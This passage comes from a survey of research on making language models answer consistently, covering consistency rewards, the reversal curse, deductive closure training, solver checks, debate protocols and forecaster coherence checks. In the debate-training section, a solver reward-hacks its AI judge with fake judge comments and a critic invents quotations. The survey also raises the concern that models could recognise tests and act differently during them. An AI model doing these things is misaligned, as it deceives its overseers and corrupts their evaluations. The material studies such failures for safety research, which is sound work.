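They measured similarity with BLEU, a formula that counts shared words and phrases. BLEU takes little compute, but it does not measure agreement in meaning. For example, "the answer is 7" shares more words with "the answer is 14" than with "seven". Training nevertheless produced large improvements in consistency, as scored by an AI judge that compared meaning. The table shows the judge's consistency scores for Qwen-2.5-3B on trivia questions and the share of answers that were exactly correct.

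| Reward | Exactly correct | Consistent across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Both, equally weighted | 60.0% | 81.8% |

The combined reward did best on both measures, which supports keeping an ordinary reward beside φ. For open-ended questions, the researchers rewarded only agreement and added a small KL penalty to stop the model from drifting towards empty but uniform replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on one question set and from 53.2% to 59.3% on another. The share of answers an AI judge considered correct rose from 74% to 78% on the first set and fell from 61% to 59% on the second.

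### Generating an answer and checking it

A model can also disagree with itself about whether its own answer is right. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) report that Gemma 2 2B's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. They call the model a generator when it completes the sentence and a validator when it judges the answer, and they want it to rank candidate answers in the same order in both roles.

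Suppose the model is more likely to continue "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog" than to continue "A bee is a kind of" with "insect". It should then also be more confident in saying "Yes" to "Is it true that a poodle is a dog?" than to the same question about bees and insects. For each such pair of checking questions, RankAlign minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x_w) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x_l)\big]\Big)$$

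where $x_w$ is the checking question whose answer the generator found more likely and $x_l$ is the other one. This looks like the DPO loss, but DPO compares two responses to one prompt, while RankAlign compares the probability of one response, "Yes", after two prompts. It also leaves out the reference model.

RankAlign raised the correlation between the two roles by 0.32 on average. For Gemma on questions about categories, such as poodles and dogs, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.94, with little loss of accuracy. On trivia it rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but Gemma became much worse at answering. The share of correct answers that were among its 100 most likely continuations fell from 89% to 45%. The Llama models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested showed no such drop. RankAlign's loss doesn't reward accuracy. It directly trains only the checking role, but both roles share the same weights,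 so the training can also change how the model answers.

### Choosing labels that fit together

A developer can also apply a consistency score to the judgements that train a reward model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a base model label comparisons without human help. Each item is a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the model must label it true or false. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high value of

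$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

The first part is high if the base model can predict each label $y_i$ from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single standard. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. $\alpha$ balances the two parts. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

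The check for contradictions prevents the search from labeling every claim "true", which would make each label easy to predict from the rest. Without the check, the search for labels on helpfulness and harmlessness almost always ended this way. With the check, a Llama 3 model trained on the resulting labels agreed with the majority of four human raters 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on human labels.

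Wen and colleagues then used the method to label 5,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They used reinforcement learning with this reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A different reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained from high-quality human labels. Wen and colleagues' assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Each score is for a single response, so the scores don't show whether either assistant contradicted itself less. The method makes the training judgements coherent, but the reward model trained on them still scores one response at a time.

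*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such searches can work. It treats coherence as the joint probability of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and argues that favouring coherent behaviours helps avoid overfitting a small set of known answers. This helps only if the pretrained model already has the relevant concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing, because the base model had no reason to use that standard.

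### Which methods still use preferences

Several of these methods use the same reinforcement learning algorithms as preference-based fine-tuning, but with a different kind of judgement.

| Method | Judge | Sampling during training | Judgements of which response is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-CTRL, refusals | Eight prompted copies of the model | Eight candidates for each side being trained | No, of whether a rule and an answer fit |
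| Rate matching | A check of the final answer | 128 responses to each prompt | No |
| Political Consistency Training | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Responses to single prompts, plus two anchors per topic | Yes, as AI grades |
| Group similarity | A word-overlap formula | 24 responses per question | No, unless accuracy is added |
| RankAlign | The model's own probabilities | None, as candidate answers are given | No |
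| Coherent label search | A base model and a logical rule | None for labelling, but many rescored labels | Yes |

The boundary is not fixed, because a developer can turn a relation between answers into preferences, as Irpan and colleagues did with clean and wrapped prompts, but the conversion can lose information. Rodriguez and colleagues tried a version of DPO that trained the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" in the checking role whenever the generator assigned an answer above-average probability. For Gemma, this raised the correlation on category questions from 0.76 to 0.81 but lowered it on synonym questions from 0.58 to about zero. RankAlign, which compared degrees of confidence between prompts, raised the correlation on the synonym questions to 0.77.

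## Tying answers to one model of the world

A relational reward can only correct contradictions between prompts that the developer has grouped together. For factual questions, Pres and colleagues describe the more ambitious aim of making every answer depend on one underlying "world state", so that changing one fact also changes every answer that follows from it. Similarly, if one spreadsheet cell holds the name of the prime minister and other cells look up that person's age, party and spouse, changing the name updates the rest.

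Answers that all describe the same possible world cannot contradict each other, so the developer would not need separate rules for paraphrases, negations and chains of comparisons. The answers could still be wrong if the model of the world they are based on is wrong.

### What "world model" means

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, define a world model as a set of possible states and a rule $s$ that assigns each input $x$ to one of them. The output of any task that fits the world model depends on the input only through its state:

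$$y = g\big(s(x)\big)$$

The function $g$ differs from task to task, while $s$ stays the same. Suppose a counter starts on the first of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" and the single move "right" both take it to the second square, so the two inputs have the same state. A model that has learned this world model should give the same answer to any question about the counter's position after either sequence.

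The world model can take one of three forms. It may be encoded in the language model's own weights and activations. It may be an explicit store of commitments that a separate program checks for contradictions. Or it may be a separate probabilistic model that assigns a probability to each claim, and the language model's answers must match those probabilities.

### The reversal curse

A model that answers from one internal picture of the world should be able to use a fact in either direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the models of the time often could not. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 paraphrases. The largest version could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

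The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise when asked for Pfeiffer's son. Base versions of Llama had the same difficulty, so it can arise without preference tuning. The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt.

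The reversal curse leaves a gap in a model's answers but need not produce a contradiction. If a model correctly names Tom Cruise's mother but answers "I don't know" when asked who her son is, neither answer is false. A consistency function that penalises only contradictions would miss this gap, whereas a complete world model would supply both names.

The gap is fairly small in more recent models, although the tests differ. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. On facts it could reproduce when shown the original passage up to the missing words, GPT-5 without reasoning correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the direction of the original text and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from nine points to two. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon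 and colleagues conclude that models store the link between the two things but have trouble recalling it in the less familiar direction.

Other studies also suggest that the order of words in training matters. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models learn inverse relations such as "husband" and "wife", and that training on facts in both orders nearly removes the gap. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing the fine-tuning data.

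A model that answers in both directions may still lack a single representation of the fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, which makes them predict either end of a sentence from the other. After this training, BERT-Large reached 86.4% accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0%. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

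The researchers then compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. These activations were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the difference between them from the difference between the activations for the fact and certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the two directions as separate entries, although their test could miss a more complicated link. If they are right, a developer who updates a fact in one direction may leave the old answer unchanged in the other.

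### Good predictions without the mechanics

Accurate answers to one kind of question don't show that a model has a picture it can use for others. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force depend on the two masses and the distance between them:

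$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers looked for the formula that best described the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

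Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often placed pieces wrongly, but the wrong board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict legal moves, but not enough to answer other questions about the board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that the same type of network can represent Newtonian forces under the right conditions. Vafa and colleagues' network had treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no built-in information about which tokens were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. Their network's activations almost exactly encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit when its input was the last 100 positions, and the force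 when its input was only the last two.

The network that was given more positions predicted orbits better, although its representation of the force was less precise. Training for accurate predictions can therefore favour a representation that suits those predictions over one that would help answer a wider range of questions. These networks learned only from simulated orbits, so the results don't show how large language models represent physics.

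### Deductive closure training

A developer can push a language model towards a single picture by training it on what follows from a fact as well as on the fact itself. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model work out these consequences. The method, DCT, has four steps:

1. Take a seed statement from a trusted source or from the model itself.
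2. Prompt the model to write statements that follow from the seed and others that contradict it.
3. Have the model estimate how likely each statement is to be true, then choose the most probable consistent set of true-or-false labels.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

If $r_j$ are the statements, including the seed, and $t_j$ are their labels, the third step maximises

$$\prod_j P(t_j \mid r_j)$$

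on the condition that, if the seed is true, everything that follows from it is true and everything that contradicts it is false.

Suppose the model gives the seed "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" a 60% chance of being true, the implication "The UK is famous for country music" 30%, and the contradictory statement "Country music originated in the United States" 90%. If the seed is true, the only consistent labels have a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the seed is false, the best labels have a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model rated it more likely true than false.

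The condition relates each generated statement only to the seed, so two generated statements can still contradict each other. The final step is ordinary imitation training on one text at a time, using targets the developer coordinated beforehand, as in consistency training with copied answers (BCT). When the seed comes from a trusted source, the method fixes its label as true and discards anything that conflicts with it.

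Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version, without the consistency check, improves accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the seed answers are right at least 80% of the time and the model answers a related question correctly 60% of the time. Training then helps if putting the correct seed answer in the prompt raises the model's accuracy on the related question to at least 75% on average, because 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The method therefore depends on seed answers that are mostly right and a model that can use them well.

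The DCT experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table compares DCT with simple prompting in the first two rows and with ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts in the rest.

| Measure | Comparison | DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims judged correctly | 71.7% | 83.5% |
| Pairs of conflicting claims both judged true | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Multi-step questions right after 10 new facts | 0.7% | 30.0% |
| Multi-step questions right after 1,000 new facts | 4.1% | 15.4% |
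| Reversed facts: child named from parent | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Reversed facts: description given from name | 3.0% | 15.7% |

In the first two rows, the model generated its own seeds, so the improvement required no outside facts. Much of the improvement came from training on the seeds that the model rated as probable, rather than from logical inference. Training on these seeds alone gave 80.0% accuracy and reduced the share of conflicting pairs judged true to 20.4%. Training on the seeds and generated contradictions, without implications, reduced this share to 12.0%.

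The multi-step questions come closest to testing the spreadsheet ideal. If a developer teaches a model that the prime minister is Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, the model should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. DCT handled these further changes far better than ordinary fine-tuning but still missed most of them, especially with 1,000 new facts.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues extended the same idea by having a model draw inferences across a whole dataset. They put the training documents in the prompt, asked the model to connect one document with the others, and added the results to the training data. They also had it rephrase and reverse individual sentences. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose between candidate names, its accuracy on reversed facts about Berglund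 and colleagues' invented celebrities rose from near zero to almost perfect. The prompt for rewriting sentences included examples of reversals, so this is a less demanding test of general inference than it seems.

Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings. But when training gave only one fact about a category, such as the larger category it belonged to, the model had trouble inferring the rest, even with the added data.

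### Commitments checked by a solver

An explicit store doesn't require the network itself to have a coherent picture of the world. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 390 cases, such as scheduling problems and access rules. Each case comes with bundles of about five related questions. For each question, the model must decide whether the case's facts prove a statement, refute it or leave it open.

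Their system translates each answer into a logical formula, called a commitment, and adds it to the store. After $t$ answers, the store is

$$B_t = F \wedge c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_t$$

where $F$ contains the facts of the case, $c_1$ to $c_t$ are the commitments, and $\wedge$ means "and". A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true, then checks the store. With a handful of questions at a time, this is usually fast.

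Suppose the model has answered that Ann is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carla, and now answers that Carla is older than Ann. The solver detects that the three commitments conflict. The system then shows them to the model and prompts it to revise them, preferably by changing the newest answer. If two attempts fail, the system drops the new commitment and answers "unknown".

The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1. A bundle counts as consistent if its commitments and the facts of the case can all be true together.

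| Method | Correct answers | Consistent bundles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question answered separately | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 answers | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Voting gave the most correct answers but left more than a third of the bundles inconsistent, because it treats each question separately. In the other four models that Salla and colleagues tested in full, repair raised the share of consistent bundles from 46–55% to 88–92%. The share of "unknown" answers hardly changed in the two models for which the paper reports it, which matters because a system could avoid every contradiction by always answering "unknown".

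This method is much easier to apply to the benchmarks than to real-world questions, because each benchmark case supplies the relevant facts. A general chatbot would need a store of facts about everything its users might ask about. The translation into logic can also go wrong, as it did in eight of 100 cases that annotators checked by hand.

The repair changes the model's outputs but not its weights. If a developer removes the store, the contradictions can return. To make the model's answers consistent across conversations with different users, the developer would have to use one store for all of those conversations.

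### A separate model of probabilities

Logical commitments are either true or false, but many answers are uncertain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that works with probabilities. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. The system is meant to explain the world rather than imitate or please people, so it is an alternative to preference-based fine-tuning.

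In such a system, the probability of a claim is an average over theories, weighted by how well the data $D$ support each one:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{claim} \mid T)$$

Here $T$ runs over the theories. Suppose that, given the data, one theory has a weight of 0.8 and its rival 0.2, and that a claim has a 90% chance of being true under the first and 40% under the second. The claim then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%, and its negation has 20%. If new evidence makes the theories equally likely, the probabilities become 65% and 35%. They still add up to 100% because both are calculated from the same theories and weights.

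There are far too many possible theories to add up in full, so a neural network would have to approximate the answers. If it estimated each probability separately, it could become incoherent again, for instance by giving a claim 80% and its negation 30%. The guarantee of coherence applies to the exact calculation, and a real system would be close to coherent only if its approximation were good.

A developer could also keep an ordinary assistant and use the separate model to reward its answers. If $P_W$ is the probability that the separate model gives to the claim made in response $y$, the reward could be $\log P_W(y)$. With the usual KL penalty and $\beta = 1$, the best policy would be

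$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P_W(y)$$

In the running example, the assistant supports 7 as the greatest common divisor 95% of the time after the plain question and 20% after the question that mentions 14. If the separate model assigns a probability of 99% to 7 and 1% to 14, these figures rise to almost 100% and 96%. The two answers then agree 96% of the time, up from 23%. The reward scores each response separately, but it favours the same answer after both questions because it always comes from the same model of the facts.

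Pres and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, are concerned that strong pressure to behave consistently in many contexts may lead a model to form a compact picture of itself, including how developers train and test it. This could help the model recognise tests and behave differently during them. Pres and colleagues do not consider this a decisive objection, and they argue that a model that describes itself reliably would be easier to oversee.

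### What researchers have tested as training

In machine learning, regularisation means adding something to training that favours one kind of solution over others. World-model regularisation would favour answers that fit a single picture of the facts. Deductive closure training and the method of Lampinen and colleagues test an indirect form of this by training a model on inferred consequences. Both improve answers to related questions, but neither study shows that the improved answers come from one shared picture. Neither method uses preference data, although Akyürek and colleagues suggest a variant of deductive closure training that would train a model to give true statements a higher probability than false ones, much as DPO does with preferred and rejected responses.

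More direct ways of tying answers to one model of the world are still proposals in these papers. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest training objectives that link the two directions of a fact inside the network. Salla and colleagues leave training with their commitment store to future work. Bengio and colleagues present a design and a research plan for Scientist AI, but no trained system. Pres and colleagues propose having a model that predicts orbits also output the law behind its predictions, and rewarding it when that law reproduces the planets' positions. They add that the explanation must be simpler than the system it explains, or it would merely restate the predictive model.

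## Finding contradictions by debate and cross-questioning

A judge can notice that two answers conflict even if the model that gave them has no consistent view of the world. Someone has to find the conflicting answer and show it to the judge, and a second model can do this if it is rewarded for doing so.

### Two models and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models to win debates. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's errors and contradictions. The proposal rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

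One of their examples shows how requiring consistency can expose a lie. Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the prime numbers up to a million. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. Since her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice has to split it in the same way, and after about 20 rounds the range contains a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's answers add up and whether the last number is prime, without counting the primes.

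Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won more often when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it (88.9% of debates) than when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar (74.4%). The players were search programs, so the experiment did not test whether training makes a model honest.

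Both models receive the whole transcript, so contradictions within a debate are failures of local coherence. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as "an independent game". A model that argues for 7 in one debate and for 14 in another is not penalized for the mismatch. It loses the second debate only if its opponent shows that 14 does not divide 21. Debate can therefore make answers consistent by making them correct, as ordinary rewards for correct answers do.

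### Questioning a copy

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. People debated tricky physics questions before judges who did not know the subject, and dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by being vague. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the displacement of the ice and air together would make it overflow, but there is no such increase. The debater could pick either meaning, depending on which step the opponent attacked.

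Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has no access to the debate since then, so it can't tailor its explanation of "displacement" to later arguments. If its answers consistently refer to the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they consistently refer to ice and air, the opponent attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, the opponent quotes two that conflict.

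In an idealised model where debaters have unlimited ability, cross-examination extends the range of problems debate can solve from those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (PSPACE) to those whose solutions may take exponentially long to check (NEXP). Barnes and colleagues also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but gave no figures for how much it improved the judges' accuracy.

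The copy answers in a separate conversation, as the copies do in Luo and colleagues' guessing game. Cross-examination can therefore detect global inconsistency, at least between conversations that begin the same way. A developer could extend it to unrelated conversations by letting the opponent question a fresh copy that has seen none of the debate. In the running example, the model says "yes" to the user who suggests 14. A critic could ask a fresh copy the plain question about 56 and 21, get "7", and show the judge both answers. The reward would then be relational, and would favour agreement itself if the judge marked down every contradiction.

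Barnes and colleagues' rules, however, let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If the model answers 7 to the plain question 95% of the time and 14 otherwise, there is a 40% chance that ten tries will produce at least one 14. A critic could then use that 14 to attack the correct reply, "no, it is 7". Showing the judge all ten answers would prevent this.

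### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the other side's argument fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can find the error.

Suppose the question is whether an enormous number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors may be too hard for either debater. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value $X$ and none from $X$ up, so it must be prime. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Splitting the range again doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor.

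The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument whose individual steps nearly always pass inspection. Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, so the problem isn't confined to factoring. Questioning a copy doesn't solve the problem, because the copy doesn't know where the mistake is either.

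### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the second debater's task. The prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The estimator doesn't have to find the false one, but only has to state how likely the claims are to be true. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
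2. The prover lists subclaims that would settle the current claim.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

If $p$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and $p'$ is the probability that its new estimates imply, the prover's expected reward for the round is

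$$w\,a\,(p' - p)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right, and the weight $w$ grows each round. Suppose the estimator gives a claim 80% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply only 60%. If the prover called the 80% too high, it earns 0.2 times the weight, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement replaces $p'$.

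This reward directly penalises incoherent probabilities. An estimator that gives a true claim a low probability must either contradict itself in a later round or keep giving true subclaims low probabilities until the human judge corrects it. Because the weights grow, an honest prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still give the whole argument a 0% chance of holding. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only ten points. If the prover uses another obfuscated argument at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

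Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subquestion correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors have a limited effect on the conclusion. Stability requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, overturning a quarter of those studies removes the majority, so $\rho = 4$. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has $\rho = 100$, because a 1% error rate at every step can make the argument fail every time.

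Stability is needed only to confirm true arguments. An honest estimator can avoid losing even to an unstable argument, but it needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Because true arguments must be stable, the protocol rejects some correct ones, namely those that depend on a long chain of exact steps. Three of the authors found an error in the original definition of stability, and the paper has since used a corrected one.

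The guarantee may be hard to exploit in practice. Under it, an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the breakdown. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, this minimum is 1/256, while the reward in the last round alone can approach 1. Noise in training could easily hide such a small advantage.

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) made an early attempt to train the two roles and found that the models did not learn to reason truthfully. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the models had only a billion parameters and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, so they did not test the reward for coherence between rounds.

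### Experiments with trained debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used preference-based fine-tuning to train a model to debate. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a tuned version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages of the story that they quoted. The researchers generated pairs of speeches for the same side and used a variant of DPO to make the model prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

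The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the training never used the correct answers. When the researchers instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy did not improve as the model became more persuasive. But the researchers assigned the sides in the debates, so the same model learned to defend the right answer in one debate and the wrong one in another. This training may help a judge, but it does not train the model to settle on one answer.

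In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them. The model chose its own answer to each problem. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic received the rest.

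Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge, for instance by adding comments that seemed to come from the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Training with rewards from a program that had the correct answers gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than the judge that saw a single solution.

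Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A critic like this could also invent contradictions, so the software should insert the copy's actual answers during cross-examination.

Debate doesn't help every judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat one-sided argument only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a conversation with a single persuader did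 not. Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant.

None of these experiments measured whether a debater's answers agree across separate conversations. Carro and colleagues came closest, but they tested the judges. For example, some judges read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answered a question about an accident in 2000 that also depended on whether such aircraft had ever flown commercially. In this part of the study, the judges' accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The debaters kept to one general position across all the debates on a topic, but only because their prompts told them to.

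Researchers could use Kenton and colleagues' design to test directly whether debate training makes a model's answers more consistent. They could ask the model reworded versions of the same problems in new conversations, before and after training, and count the conflicting answers. The increase in accuracy should by itself produce some extra agreement, so they would also need to compare models that are equally accurate.

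### Checks that need no correct answers

In automatic cross-questioning, a program asks a model several related questions and compares the answers using a fixed rule, without debaters or judges. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this for models whose answers people cannot verify, such as a chess program that plays better than any human. A person may not know the true value of a position but can know that two positions must have the same value. The paper's checks have the same "if $R$, then $S$" form as the consistency function φ.

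Forecasts suit this approach because nobody knows the right answer until later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten checks based on the rules of probability and asked the models each question separately. They scored incoherence by the risk-free profit a bettor could make from it.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and its negation 60% as well. In the betting market that the researchers imagine, a bettor can move a stated probability from $q$ to $p$. The bettor then receives $\ln(p/q)$ dollars if the event happens and $\ln\big((1-p)/(1-q)\big)$ dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The best plan here is to move both probabilities to 50%:

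| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | −18.2 cents | +22.3 cents |
| Bet on its negation | +22.3 cents | −18.2 cents |
| Total | +4.1 cents | +4.1 cents |

The bettor gains 4.1 cents either way, so the incoherence score is 0.041. For a probability $a$ of an event and $b$ of its negation, the general formula is

$$-2 \ln\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\,\Big)$$

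The score is zero when $a$ and $b$ add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01. An error of the same size scores higher near certainty, so 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, score 0.057.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs. The researchers tested whether such failures predict bad forecasts by comparing various forecasters' incoherence scores with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The table shows the correlations. A positive number means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

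| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

More coherent forecasters were generally more accurate, but the strength and direction of this link depended on the check. On the simplest check, negation, more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate on news questions, while coherence on the conditional probability check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. General ability probably explains part of the link, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU exam questions also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. There were few forecasters, so the exact figures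 may not hold for other models.

### Detecting, repairing and training away

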